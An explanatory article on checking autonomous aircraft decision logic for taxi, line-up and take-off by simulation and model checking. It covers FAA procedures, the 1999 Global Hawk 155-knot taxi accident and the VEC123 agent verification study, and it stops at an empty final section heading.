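# Verifying autonomous aircraft decision logic for ground operations in simulation

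## Aircraft ground operations and two ways of checking the software that runs them

The decision logic of an autonomous aircraft is the part of its software that chooses actions in pursuit of goals people have set. On the ground, those choices are mostly about permission and timing, such as when to leave the parking area, where to stop, whether to enter a runway, and whether to begin or abandon a take-off. Engineers can check the decision logic in two main ways before using it on a real aircraft. They can run it in a flight simulator and watch what happens, or they can use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precisely written requirement.

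A regulator may review either kind of result. Before a new type of aircraft can fly in civil airspace, its maker must show that it complies with the regulations, a process called certification. Webster, Cameron and colleagues explain in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that this is hard for unmanned aircraft because the existing rules assume an on-board pilot, so every job that pilot did now needs its own evidence. British guidelines at the time asked that an unmanned aircraft be at least as safe as a manned one, behave in an equivalent way, and operate alongside other traffic and air traffic control without requiring changes to either.

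### From the ramp to the runway

A flight starts at the ramp, where aircraft park. Taxiways connect the ramp to the runways, and an aircraft taxis along them under its own power. It typically moves at 16 to 19 knots (30 to 35 km/h), which is slow enough to stop quickly. Most steps from here on need a clearance, which is permission from air traffic control for a specific movement.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes these procedures. Under *Section 3. Airport Operations*, part of the FAA's manual for pilots, an aircraft needs approval before it enters the movement area, the taxiways and runways that a working control tower manages. The controller names the departure runway, gives a route, and adds any place where the aircraft must stop short of a runway. The pilot reads back the runway and any instruction to hold short of it. These instructions allow the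 aircraft to taxi to its departure runway but not onto it. If the route crosses another runway, the crossing needs its own clearance. Under the FAA's *Section 7. Taxi and Ground Movement Procedures*, written for controllers, the aircraft must normally finish one crossing before it receives permission for the next. Controllers also do not use the word "cleared" in taxi instructions, to prevent misunderstandings on the radio.

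The taxi route ends at the hold-short line, which is four yellow stripes across the taxiway, two solid and two dashed, with the solid pair on the side where the aircraft waits. Under the FAA's *Section 3. Airport Marking Aids and Signs*, an aircraft holding there must stop with no part of it beyond the marking. So software that tracks the position of the wheels, or of a satellite antenna on the roof, has to allow for the length of aircraft in front of that point.

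According to the FAA's *Explicit Runway Crossing Procedure and Rule Changes*, an aircraft may enter a runway only with an instruction to cross it, a take-off clearance for it, or an instruction to "line up and wait" on it. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Departure Procedures*, an aircraft told to line up and wait taxis onto the runway, turns to face the direction of departure and stops. It begins its take-off roll only once it has take-off clearance. Under the FAA's *Chapter 3. Airport Traffic Control*, controllers use the instruction when traffic prevents them from giving that clearance yet. The aircraft may therefore be sitting on a runway that others are about to cross or land on, so the FAA wants pilots to scan the runway's full length before and while they enter it.

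The typical accident risk in ground operations is the runway incursion, which the FAA's *PHAK Appendix 1*, from a handbook for pilots, defines as "the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle, or person" on the protected surface for landings and take-offs. In 2012 the FAA said about three occurred each day at US airports with towers. An aircraft can also run off the pavement, hit a worker or a vehicle, or damage something behind it with its jet blast. Clearances don't remove these risks, because controllers issue them based on the traffic they know about. Decision logic that obeyed every instruction could still hit a vehicle, and the FAA leaves the pilot responsible for avoiding collisions even when the aircraft is where the tower sent it.

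### V1

The most important speed during the take-off roll is V1, above which a take-off is no longer rejected because the aircraft might not stop before the runway ends. *§ 1.2 Abbreviations and symbols* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, legally defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action, such as braking or reducing thrust, to stop within the calculated distance. It also defines V1 as the lowest speed at which the pilot, after losing the most critical engine, can continue the take-off and still reach the required height in the distance available.

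Manufacturers set V1 separately for different weights, configurations, temperatures and airfield elevations. They usually choose it so that stopping and continuing need the same length of runway. Many people call V1 the "decision speed", a name that Lacagnina (2011) argues is dangerous in *High Time to Redefine V1*. Regulators dropped the term in the late 1990s because it suggests that the pilot decides at V1, when the pilot must decide earlier and take the first stopping action by V1.

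Software that decides whether to abort a takeoff must allow for the delay between a warning and braking. Suppose an aircraft gains four knots every second and its computers take two seconds to apply the brakes after a warning. If the warning arrives five knots below V1, braking starts three knots above it, which is too late. The software would therefore have to continue the takeoff if a warning arrived less than eight knots below V1. The stopping distance also assumes that the brakes work. Certification allows for worn brakes and wet runways, but an aircraft whose brakes have failed completely cannot rely on V1 to decide whether it can stop.

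### Deciding and steering

To hold at a line, an autonomous aircraft needs one process to decide that it must stop there and another to work the brakes. In the design Webster and colleagues use, the decision logic determines when to taxi and what to ask the tower, then passes its choice to a flight control system, which works out the exact commands for the engine, steering and brakes.

The flight control system is a feedback controller: many times a second, it measures the aircraft's state, compares that with the state it should be in, and corrects any difference. Engineers have long experience of analysing such controllers with equations. Decision logic consists of distinct choices, such as "hold" and "go", with no smooth path between them. A hybrid automaton can model both jobs together, as a set of discrete modes with equations of motion inside each one. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making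 in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue for keeping them separate, because hybrid automata cope poorly as the decisions become more complex and make it difficult to explain why the system did what it did.

The drawback of this separation is that the decision logic relies on other software to interpret raw measurements. That software turns "nose 2.3 metres before the line, speed 0.1 knots" into "stopped at the hold-short line", and if the translation is wrong, even flawless decision logic will make the wrong choice.

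Webster and colleagues wrote the decision logic for their simulated aircraft, VEC123, as an agent, which is a program that chooses actions based on its beliefs, goals and a library of plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "the aircraft is waiting at the ramp", and it can be false. A goal is a condition the program acts to bring about, such as a completed mission. These words are metaphors, as the researchers stress, and don't imply that the program has a mind. A programmer writes each plan in advance, in three parts: an event that triggers it, a guard that must be true before it can run, and a list of things to do.

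One of the VEC123 plans, paraphrased here, is triggered by the agent's next routine check of its subsystems. Its guard lets it run only if the agent holds five beliefs: that the aircraft is waiting at the ramp, that the agent has been waiting for an answer about taxi clearance, that the tower has now granted it, that the aircraft's position is known, and that its fuel level is known. The agent then stops waiting for clearance, asks the route planner for a taxi route, and records that it is waiting for the route. After an incident, an investigator could look up which plan ran and which beliefs satisfied its guard, which is a large part of why researchers like this style of program for aircraft.

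### Many flights, or every case

In a simulator, the decision logic runs against a detailed model of the aircraft and its surroundings, including tyre grip, wind and the time the aircraft takes to slow down. Engineers can stage a brake failure in front of a crossing airliner without endangering anyone, and far more cheaply than with a prototype. Simple simulations can also be useful. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs that had occurred in a robot's field test. However, reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one. A simulation campaign also has a finite number of runs, so it cannot guarantee how the software will behave in situations it did not cover.

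In model checking, a tool automatically explores every reachable state of a program, or of a model of it, to see whether a stated requirement always holds.

Suppose a small program decides only whether an aircraft should cross the hold-short line and line up. It has three yes/no inputs: whether the tower has given line-up clearance, whether the runway is clear, and whether the brakes work. The aircraft should go only if all three are yes, but the programmer forgot to make the program check the brake input.

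| Clearance | Runway clear | Brakes work | Correct choice | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | go | go |
| yes | yes | no | hold | **go** |
| yes | no | yes | hold | hold |
| yes | no | no | hold | hold |
| no | yes | yes | hold | hold |
| no | yes | no | hold | hold |
| no | no | yes | hold | hold |
| no | no | no | hold | hold |

The program is wrong in one case out of eight. A team could simulate a hundred departures in fog, crosswinds and heavy traffic without seeing the fault if none of them included a brake failure. A model checker tries all eight rows, so it will find the fault in the second. Once the programmer has fixed it, a clean result covers every combination of the three inputs.

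Each extra yes/no input doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten inputs give 1,024 rows, twenty give 1,048,576, and thirty give more than a billion. The number of cases also grows with each repeated check. If the toy program checks its inputs ten times and any of them may change between checks, there are 8 to the power of 10 possible histories, which is also more than a billion. A model checker can save work by skipping states it has already visited, but a program that stores information about its past has more distinct states to visit. Computer scientists call this growth in the number of states "state explosion", and it is the main limit on the method.

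(Random simulation doesn't escape the problem. If one combination of twenty inputs is fatal and all are equally likely, a thousand random runs will miss it about 99.9% of the time.)

Designers limit state explosion by reducing the number of values the decision logic has to distinguish. Storing a distance as one of a thousand values can multiply the number of states by a thousand, while storing only whether the distance is safe can at most double it. Webster and colleagues also made their agent query its subsystems one at a time, partly to reduce the possible combinations of incoming messages.

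Agent JPF checks the agent program itself rather than a separate mathematical description of it. It builds on Java PathFinder, a NASA program that runs Java code in a controlled environment and explores each possibility in turn wherever more than one thing could happen next. If the requirement fails in some state, the tool stops and reports an error. Checking real code takes minutes, hours or even days, while checking an abstract model may take seconds, but it avoids the risk that a hand-made model differs from the program.

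The outside world still has to be represented by an environment model. Dennis and colleagues build theirs by listing every kind of information the agent can receive and having the model checker try all combinations, plausible or not. In the toy example, the runway could be blocked at one check, clear at the next and blocked again at the third, faster than any aircraft could move. The tool can therefore raise false alarms by reporting failures that are physically impossible. But if the list of inputs is complete, a requirement that holds for every combination also holds for those that can really occur.

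The yes/no model leaves out nearly everything a simulator is good at. The toy table represents the brakes with a single bit, which records whether they work. On a wet taxiway, working brakes might still stop the aircraft three metres past the line, and searching all eight rows of the table would not reveal this.

### Rules a tool can check

A model checker also needs the requirement in a form it can evaluate. A sentence of aviation law is too open to interpretation, so engineers rewrite it as a property, which is a requirement stated in formal logic. They usually use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if".

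"Always", written □, means that a condition holds in the current state and every later one. For example, a property for ground operations could be that whenever the aircraft is past the hold-short line, it always has clearance to be there. A single moment past the line without clearance violates this property, and any simulated flight that includes such a moment will expose the violation.

"Eventually", written ◇, means now or at some later point. For example, a property might state that if the aircraft has taxi clearance and a clear route, it eventually reaches the hold-short line. Properties like this catch a program that breaks no rules only because it never leaves the ramp. A simulated run can't strictly refute one, because an aircraft that is still parked when the run ends might have moved later. A model checker can, by finding a loop of states that the program could repeat forever without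 the aircraft reaching the line. Plain "eventually" sets no deadline, so an arrival days later would still satisfy the property. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes extended logics that can require arrival within a stated time.

Agents need one more operator, B, for "the agent believes". Webster and colleagues express part of the rule against taxiing without permission as

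□ (B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven)

or, in words: always, if the agent believes the aircraft is taxiing, it believes it has taxi clearance. Nothing in the formula mentions where the aircraft actually is. Dennis and colleagues defend this as the right target. No one can exhaustively verify the real world, they argue, and what matters most about decision logic is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. So they replace "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening".

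Proving a property of the agent's beliefs is weaker than proving one about the aircraft's behaviour. If a position sensor is wrong by ten metres, the aircraft can roll over the hold-short line while its agent believes it is still short of it, and the property about beliefs still holds. Somebody has to show separately that the sensors and the flight control system work correctly, and simulation with imperfect sensors is one way to look for problems there. Sogokon and colleagues add that a proof is meaningful only if the formula captures what the regulation intended and the model is faithful to the actual aircraft, neither of which a model checker can confirm.

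### Rules that may give way

Some requirements are safety rules that must hold in every state, such as never entering a runway without clearance. A single counterexample means the program is wrong and needs fixing. Other requirements must allow exceptions. An aircraft should avoid damaging property, for example, but it should hit a runway light if the only alternative is hitting a person.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues treat requirements of this second kind as ethical constraints that the agent may break only when every alternative is worse. They define "worse" with an ethical policy, which ranks kinds of harm by how bad it is to risk each. The agent's ordinary plans already follow the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots obey, and the ranking matters when no such plan exists or the one in use has stopped working. In *Formal verification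 of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), the same researchers expect that an autonomous system will eventually face a complex ethical decision as well as the question of whether to obey a rule.

Their test case, an aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up, shows why an "always" property isn't enough. If every direction the aircraft can take risks hitting something, "the aircraft never risks a collision" is false whatever the software does, so a model checker will report a failure even for the best possible program. The useful property is that whenever the agent chooses a plan that risks some harm, no available plan was better under the policy. A tool can check this property but not whether the policy itself is right, and Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They also doubt that asking the people affected for their values would be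 enough to guarantee a correct system.

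## The Global Hawk that was told to taxi at 155 knots

On 6 December 1999 an unmanned Global Hawk landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, stopped on the runway, then accelerated and ran off it. The aircraft was following a command to taxi at 155 knots (287 km/h), about eight times a normal taxi speed. Planning software had written that speed into the mission before take-off, without anyone choosing it, in a part of the plan meant for emergencies.

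Global Hawk is a jet reconnaissance aircraft with a 116-foot wingspan, built to fly for more than a day at around 60,000 feet with its crew on the ground. In 1999 it was still a test aircraft, though the US military was already trying it out in exercises. Its manufacturer, Ryan, ran the flight tests.

### From a temperature problem to the desert

*Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), a history of the test programme by the research institute RAND, describes the flight, which was the programme's 41st. A temperature problem in the electronics compartment cut the mission short, and the command to return early put the aircraft into contingency mode, in which it follows a route that planners have prepared for trouble. Edwards was busy with other traffic, so the aircraft had to use a secondary contingency plan, with its own landing and its own taxi route. It landed without problems.

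The aircraft then received the command to begin taxiing. According to Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, it gained so much speed that it couldn't make a turn, ran off the runway and collapsed its nose gear. It came to rest with its nose buried in the sand. (Williams has it landing at an alternate airport, but the Air Force's own statement put the landing at Edwards.)

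Neither account gives the speed the aircraft reached, which could have been far below 155 knots. With the same sideways grip, the radius of the tightest possible turn grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft that can just make a turn at 19 knots needs ten times the radius at 60 knots, and about 67 times at 155.

The Air Force put the damage at $5.3 million, including the sensors, according to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*. Flight testing stopped until March 2000. The programme also lost the use of its electro-optical and infrared camera, after losing another in a crash in March 1999. Its demonstrations never produced representative images from that type of sensor.

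### "Software glitch" and "mistakenly commanded"

When the accident board's findings came out in April 2000, the press described the cause in two ways. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, blamed a "software glitch", while Aviation Week wrote that the aircraft "was mistakenly commanded to taxi at 155 knots". The two accounts describe different points in the same chain of events, although the first suggests that a computer failed and the second that somebody typed the wrong number.

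Williams, an FAA researcher who had the board's complete report, gives the fullest explanation. In a 2004 paper, he attributed the speed to a bug in the automated mission planning software, and in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (2006), he explained how the bug worked.

A mission plan lists waypoints, which are positions the aircraft must pass through, and the speed to hold between them. The developers wanted Global Hawk to descend at 155 knots, so they had the planning software set that speed between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a specified amount. They had not expected consecutive waypoints on the ground to differ by that much, but two on the contingency taxi route did, and the software set the taxi speed between them to 155 knots.

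Williams gives neither the threshold nor the two altitudes, so it is unclear whether the airfield sloped that much or one of the altitudes was wrong.

The "glitch" was in software that ran on the ground before the flight, and the "mistaken command" was the 155-knot taxi speed it produced. The crew did not know that speed was in the plan. Williams reports no onboard failure during the taxi, although Liang's description of an aircraft that "suddenly accelerated" could suggest one.

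In 2006 Williams described the planning software as "performing as designed", which is a more useful account than "bug" for anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The program would have passed a test against its specification, because the specification itself used a change in altitude as a sign that the aircraft was flying.

Drezner and Leonard describe the error a little differently, writing that the plan had the aircraft accelerating and turning right, as it would after take-off. That fits what the aircraft did, but they cite press excerpts from the board's report, and Williams's descent rule is a more specific explanation of where the 155-knot figure came from.

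### The people who could have caught it

Nobody had validated the taxi commands for the contingency that the aircraft ended up using, although the official schedule allowed plenty of time. According to the board, as quoted by Williams, planning began up to 270 days before a flight. Writing and validating the plan took three to five weeks, with ten days for validation alone, starting 18 days before take-off.

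Drezner and Leonard attribute much of this to overload. The Air Force's standard planning system, which Global Hawk's planning software had to work with, could not easily handle long missions with hundreds of waypoints. Test staff were working on five or more mission plans at once. The contractors knew when they bid that a planning system suitable for sustained operations would cost significantly more. The programme chose not to pay for one because it aimed to show that the aircraft was useful to the military, and nobody had defined "useful" to include flying often.

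The 31st Test and Evaluation Squadron, an Air Force unit that at times did half the mission planning, said after the accident that it had expected a breakdown. That is easy to say in hindsight, but the accident report also listed the cumbersome planning process, the faster pace of flying and the shortage of trained people as contributing factors.

The programme changed its validation procedures after the crash. In February 2000 the Air Force made its flight test centre at Edwards the responsible test organisation, a role Ryan had largely filled until then. Some participants thought the centre would have worked more slowly and might have avoided the accident. That's hard to judge, since before the crash the centre had raised no safety concerns serious enough to call for such changes.

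The crew had the last chance to notice the error. Williams argues that the control station should show the intended taxi speed when a crew commands an aircraft to taxi. This safeguard would have been easy to add, and anyone who has worked around aircraft would recognize 155 knots as an absurd taxi speed. But somebody would still have had to read the display at the end of a flight that had already gone wrong.

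Once the aircraft was moving, the crew had little information and few controls. Merlin (2013) explains in *Crash Course*, a NASA book on accidents with remotely piloted aircraft, that Global Hawk gives its pilot no outside view, only a map with an icon for the aircraft. The pilot enters high-level commands and has no stick or throttle. In the briefing *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, Molinari, a Global Hawk pilot, lists six ways to depart from the programmed mission, such as flying a holding pattern or returning to base. All six are for an aircraft in flight. Even in flight, the pilot can only lower the airspeed from the programmed schedule, and by no more than ten knots. Neither Williams nor Drezner and Leonard mention any attempt to stop the aircraft on the runway.

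### Why the aircraft obeyed

The speed came from the loaded mission plan, and the command to taxi came through the proper channel. The on-board software evidently had no limit that ruled out taxiing at 155 knots, so it did not reject the command. A guard like those in VEC123's plans could have blocked it, but only if a programmer had thought to write one about speed.

Another Global Hawk had already followed a harmful command automatically in March 1999. Drezner and Leonard recount that staff at Nellis Air Force Base were testing the radio code that terminates a flight, unaware that a Global Hawk was in the air and able to receive it. The aircraft responded as designed and destroyed itself, with no human in the loop who could disregard the signal. The loss cost about $45 million.

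In both accidents, the on-board software correctly carried out a valid instruction that made no sense in the circumstances, so more testing of whether the aircraft followed instructions correctly would not have helped.

### The requirement that was missing

The requirement that would have blocked the command is short: while the aircraft is taxiing, its commanded speed must never exceed the taxi limit. Taking 20 knots as an example of a limit, the temporal logic version is

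□ (taxiing → commandedSpeed ≤ 20)

The property limits commanded speed because a bad command then violates it before the aircraft has moved. A limit on actual speed would also be worth having, in case the throttle sticks, but it would be violated only once the aircraft was going too fast.

The difficult part is deciding when "taxiing" is true. The planning software had in effect classified a taxi segment as a descent. A checker that used the same altitude rule to work out the flight phase would make the same mistake. It would treat "taxiing" as false, so the formula would hold and verification would pass even though the aircraft would drive into the desert.

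So the flight phase has to come from something other than altitude. Planners could label each taxi waypoint by hand, or the aircraft could use a switch in the landing gear that detects weight on the wheels. The switch is not enough by itself, because an aircraft also has weight on its wheels during the take-off and landing rolls, when it needs to go much faster than 20 knots. The property then needs two exceptions ("∧" means "and", "¬" means "not"):

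□ (onGround ∧ ¬takeoffRoll ∧ ¬landingRoll → commandedSpeed ≤ 20)

Engineers still have to decide what happens when a command breaks the rule. Before the flight, the planning system can reject the plan. After landing, the safest response is probably for the aircraft to stay put and alert the crew. It would then block a runway, which is a nuisance at a busy base but much less serious than what happened at Edwards.

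### Which check would have exposed the error

The board's findings, as Williams and RAND report them, do not compare verification methods. What follows is analysis, based on the mechanism Williams describes.

A simple range check on the speed field would probably have missed the error. Global Hawk cruises at 345 knots, so a check that accepts any speed the aircraft can fly would accept 155. The check has to depend on the flight phase. A short program could go through every segment in the plan, including the contingency routes, and reject any taxi segment above 20 knots. Because a mission plan is a finite list, this would cover every case in seconds. The program would be checking the temporal logic property above on the plan file before the flight.

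Even a crude simulator would have shown the speed climbing towards 155 knots if engineers had simulated the right contingency route all the way to parking. A run of the normal mission would never have reached that taxi segment, and neither would a contingency run that ended at touchdown. A plan with 200 waypoints and three possible emergency routes from each would have 600 emergency routes, which is a lot to simulate for a mission lasting a day. But they would probably share only a handful of taxi routes, so a team could simulate each of those once.

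Model checking could have found the error. Given the finished plan and the taxi property, a model checker would have explored the branch with an early return and a busy airfield, and reported the 155-knot command at the end of it. The model would have to include the actual speeds, because the checker could not detect the error if the command were reduced to "taxi".

A check of the planning software could also have found the fault before any mission used the software. The rule's two relevant inputs are whether the segment is a taxi segment and whether the altitude difference exceeds the threshold. That gives four combinations, which a developer could check by hand, and the speed is wrong in one of them.

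The developers didn't expect that combination to occur. If they had built the same expectation into the environment model, the model checker would have skipped the faulty case and reported success. Dennis and colleagues try every combination of inputs, plausible or not, which would have included this one. Someone might still have dismissed the result as a false alarm, reasoning that taxiways are flat.

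For this accident, the check tied to flight phase seems by far the most worthwhile. It needs no model of the aircraft and no knowledge of how the number got into the plan, so it would also have caught a typing error.

A taxi speed of 155 knots is obviously wrong, but other bad data looks normal. In November 2000 a Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet when damaged antennas caused its altimeter to report two feet. As Williams describes it, the crew commanded a landing, the helicopter descended two feet, and its control system shut down the engine because the helicopter appeared to have landed. Two feet is a normal altitude for a helicopter about to land, so no limit on the altitude value could have caught the error. The software would have needed a second source to check the reading against.

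A plan can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash* reports on a later Global Hawk whose engine failed on the way to the Middle East. The crews had not properly planned diversion airfields along the route, and the aircraft crashed into the sea near Spain. Every speed in that plan could have been within limits. To find the gap, a checker would have to test at each point on the route whether the aircraft could reach a usable runway without its engine.

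## Taxi, line-up and take-off clearances in the VEC123 study

Global Hawk's software had no rule that separated a sensible taxi command from an absurd one. Between 2011 and 2014, Matt Webster, Michael Fisher, Neil Cameron and Mike Jump at the University of Liverpool built a simulated unmanned aircraft whose rules were explicit enough for a tool to check. They named the aircraft VEC123, after the university's Virtual Engineering Centre, and called the agent that controlled it the Executive. Using a model checker, they found that the Executive could never taxi, line up or take off without believing it had clearance, but this result does not show that the belief was correct.

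### A light aircraft made of software

Cameron, Webster and colleagues (2011), in *Certification of a Civil UAS*, assembled VEC123 from an existing engineering model of a light aircraft, UK terrain from the X-Plane flight simulator, and air traffic from a modified version of the game London Control. Its mission was to fly from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland, mostly along air corridors shared with other traffic.

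On the ground, the basic flight control system steers the nose wheel to reduce the difference between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the next waypoint, and controls speed with the throttle. For take-off, it switches on an altitude controller, raises the nose and climbs at 70 knots. Cameron and colleagues expected to need a better controller once they added wind, such as one that follows a planned track along the ground.

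The Executive approves or rejects taxi routes, but it doesn't steer the aircraft or work out the routes. A separate program, the Planner, stores the taxi waypoints and works out the routes, because searching for a route takes a lot of computation and would make the Executive slower to respond. The Executive receives each route as a few numbers. In one program state that Webster and colleagues print, the taxi route is number 0, with a time of 5, a fuel use of 1 and a safety score of 90. These numbers don't indicate whether the route crosses a runway.

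### Eleven phases and seven subsystems

The final version of the Executive divides a mission into eleven flight phases. The six phases before the aircraft is flying are waiting at the ramp, taxiing, holding short of the runway, lining up, lined up and ready, and take-off. The other five are cruise, emergency avoidance, approach, landing and stopping, and taxiing to the ramp at the destination.

The 2011 list had nine phases, with none between taxiing to the hold position, taxiing to the line-up position, and take-off. The two extra phases let the agent represent standing still while it waits for the tower, as it must after an instruction to line up and wait.

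Everything the Executive knows comes from seven subsystems:

| Subsystem | What it provides |
|---|---|
| ATC | Messages from air traffic control, including clearances |
| DAS | Warnings from the detect-and-avoid sensor about nearby aircraft |
| Env | Weather, closed airspace and changed rules at aerodromes |
| Fuel | The fuel level |
| Nav | The aircraft's position |
| Planner | Routes |
| Veh | The health of the aircraft's own systems, and its flight phase |

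The Executive polls the subsystems, sending each one a request in turn and receiving its reply before moving on. Polling was meant to stop the subsystems from flooding the Executive with messages and to make model checking easier.

Polling reduces the number of possible message sequences. Suppose each of the seven subsystems has one message to send, with two possible contents. If they can send at any time, the messages can arrive in 5,040 orders, each with 128 combinations of contents, which makes 645,120 possible sequences. Polling the subsystems in a fixed order leaves 128. A model checker can merge sequences that end in the same state, but identifying them takes some computation.

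The drawback is that the Executive reads even an urgent message only when its turn comes in the polling order. If a full round of polling took half a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots could travel about 15 metres before the Executive received the tower's instruction to stop.

### One departure, plan by plan

The Executive's plans are in Gwendolen, a programming language that researchers at Liverpool and Durham designed for agents they intended to verify. Beliefs, goals and plans are built into the language. A simplified version of one plan looks like this, with the triggering event first, the guard in braces and the actions after the arrow:

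next poll : {position known, fuel level known} ← request taxi clearance, wait for the answer

The plans that Webster and colleagues print take VEC123 through the following steps at the ramp:

1. The agent starts up and adopts the goal of completing its mission.
2. It connects to the simulator and asks Veh for the flight phase. Veh replies that the aircraft is waiting at the ramp.
3. It asks Fuel for the fuel level, and then Nav for the position.
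4. With both answers in hand, it asks ATC for taxi clearance.
5. When the tower grants clearance, it asks the Planner for a taxi route.
6. Before it leaves the ramp, it also asks the Planner for a route to the destination.

The guards enforce this order. If an answer is slow to arrive, other plans keep polling so that the agent doesn't freeze.

The agent has to change its flight phase to start moving. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, shows how an intermediate version from 2012 did this. When the autopilot reported that a phase was complete, the agent sent it the next phase, deleted its belief about the old one and added a belief about the new one. The plan locked these actions so that nothing else could happen between them. One plan moved the aircraft from the ramp to the holding position,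 and another moved it from there to the line-up position.

Neither of those two plans has a clearance in its guard, so in that version the permission would have had to come from elsewhere, for example from an autopilot that withheld its "phase complete" message until the tower had answered. In the final version, the plan that requests the route has taxi clearance in its guard. The aircraft then holds short of the runway until it has line-up clearance, and waits on the runway until it has take-off clearance.

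### From a sketch in SPIN to the program itself

Webster, Fisher and colleagues began with a much simpler model, described in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They consulted engineers at BAE Systems and modelled fragments of a typical control system to check with SPIN, a widely used model checker. The model had four processes that exchanged messages: the Executive, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. Air traffic control could grant or refuse taxi clearance, and the sensor unit and navigation manager could raise alerts at any moment.

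They chose three rules from the roughly 15,000 words of Britain's Rules of the Air. An aircraft must turn right when another approaches head-on, must make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission. They avoided rules about specific heights and distances, which the model could not represent. The first two appealed to them partly because they can conflict. For SPIN, the taxi rule became

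□ (state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition → haveATCTaxiClearance)

SPIN needed only milliseconds to confirm a rule.

In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer technical report on the same work, Webster, Fisher and colleagues also rebuilt the model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. With perfect sensors, all three rules held in every run. They then gave the Executive a 5% chance of failing to register an aircraft approaching head-on. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that the Executive would be in its avoidance state whenever an aircraft was approaching, below the sensor's 0.95.

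This is probably because the rule has to hold throughout a run, and a run can contain several encounters. The chance of detecting every aircraft is about 0.90 with two encounters and 0.86 with three.

The PRISM model did not include radio errors, so the taxi rule passed. If the software that interprets the tower's messages got 99.9% of them right, about one departure in 330 would include a mistake, assuming three clearances per departure. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, such as missing a clearance and having to request it again. Still, Webster and colleagues note that a single failure with catastrophic consequences must occur no more than once in a billion flying hours.

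SPIN and PRISM were fast, but they checked only models of a control system and had no built-in way to represent beliefs and goals. So the researchers rewrote the Executive in Gwendolen and checked the program itself with Agent Java PathFinder (Agent JPF), even though this was much slower. The agent has 36 plans in the technical report and 44 in the conference paper.

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) explains how the tool works. A Gwendolen program runs inside an interpreter written in Java, and the model checker explores what the interpreter can do. Checking the property after every Java instruction would take far too long, so the tool generally checks it once per reasoning cycle, the loop in which the agent takes in information, selects a plan and carries out a step of it. As a result, it can miss a belief that appears and disappears within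 a single cycle. The tool also ignores counters and other bookkeeping when it compares states. It has outlasted the VEC123 project, and *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) documents a recent version.

Webster and colleagues deliberately added a realistic programming mistake to the Executive to test whether the tool would catch it. Normally, avoiding another aircraft takes priority over navigation. Without that priority, the Executive turned right to avoid an approaching aircraft and then turned left again to follow its route. The tool found the fault when it checked the rule about turning right.

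They then refined the agent so that the new Executive turned left if the approaching aircraft was visibly about to turn left, as a sensible pilot would. This would have violated the original formula, so they replaced it with three formulas covering the cases where the other aircraft intended to turn left, intended to turn right, or had unknown intentions.

### Turning a rule into a formula

The final study has 23 numbered properties. Some come from the Rules of the Air. Others come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the conduct that people expect of a competent pilot even where no rule spells it out. The fourth property covers clearances and consists of three formulas:

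□ (B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven)

□ (B lineUp → B lineUpClearanceGiven)

□ (B takeOff → B takeOffClearanceGiven)

The first property is the taxi formula from the introduction to temporal logic. The other two likewise require that whenever the agent believes it is lining up or taking off, it believes it has clearance to do so. The Executive satisfied all three.

The rule behind them forbids an aircraft to taxi on the apron or manoeuvring area of an aerodrome without permission. That permission can come from the person in charge of the aerodrome or from the air traffic unit on watch. The first formula keeps the rule's logic but loses much of its content:

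| In the rule | In the formula | What the formula leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No taxiing without permission | □ and → | Nothing |
| Taxi | B taxying | Whether the aircraft is actually moving |
| On the apron or manoeuvring area | No term | Where the aircraft is |
| Permission from one of two authorities | B taxiClearanceGiven | Who gave it, and for which route |

The missing route matters most at a busy airport. Under FAA procedures, an aircraft needs separate permission for each runway it crosses, but the formula treats taxi clearance as a single yes or no. An Executive with permission to taxi could therefore cross an active runway without separate permission and still satisfy the property. Webster and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the Planner produces only routes the tower has cleared. That may be a reasonable division of work, but it leaves a large part of the taxi rule to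 a program they did not verify.

The tower can also cancel a take-off clearance. The agent then has to delete the matching belief, and the formula still holds until it does. None of the 23 properties requires the agent to delete the belief.

The clearance property also appears to cover only taxiing before departure, although the Executive has a separate phase for taxiing at the destination. Webster and colleagues print the six plans that take the aircraft from touchdown to the ramp, in which the agent checks its fuel and position, gets a taxi route from the Planner and sets off without asking the tower for anything. They may have assumed that the aircraft had permission at that stage, but the rule makes no such exception, and Global Hawk's accident happened during this part of a flight.

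A formula this short is also easy to get wrong. In the technical report, the taxi formula contains a stray "not", so it requires the agent not to believe it has clearance whenever it is taxiing. This is almost certainly a misprint, because an agent that taxied properly would have failed the check. The formula is correct in the conference paper. A model checker would have accepted either version as input, so someone has to check each formula against the rule it came from.

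### From beliefs to facts

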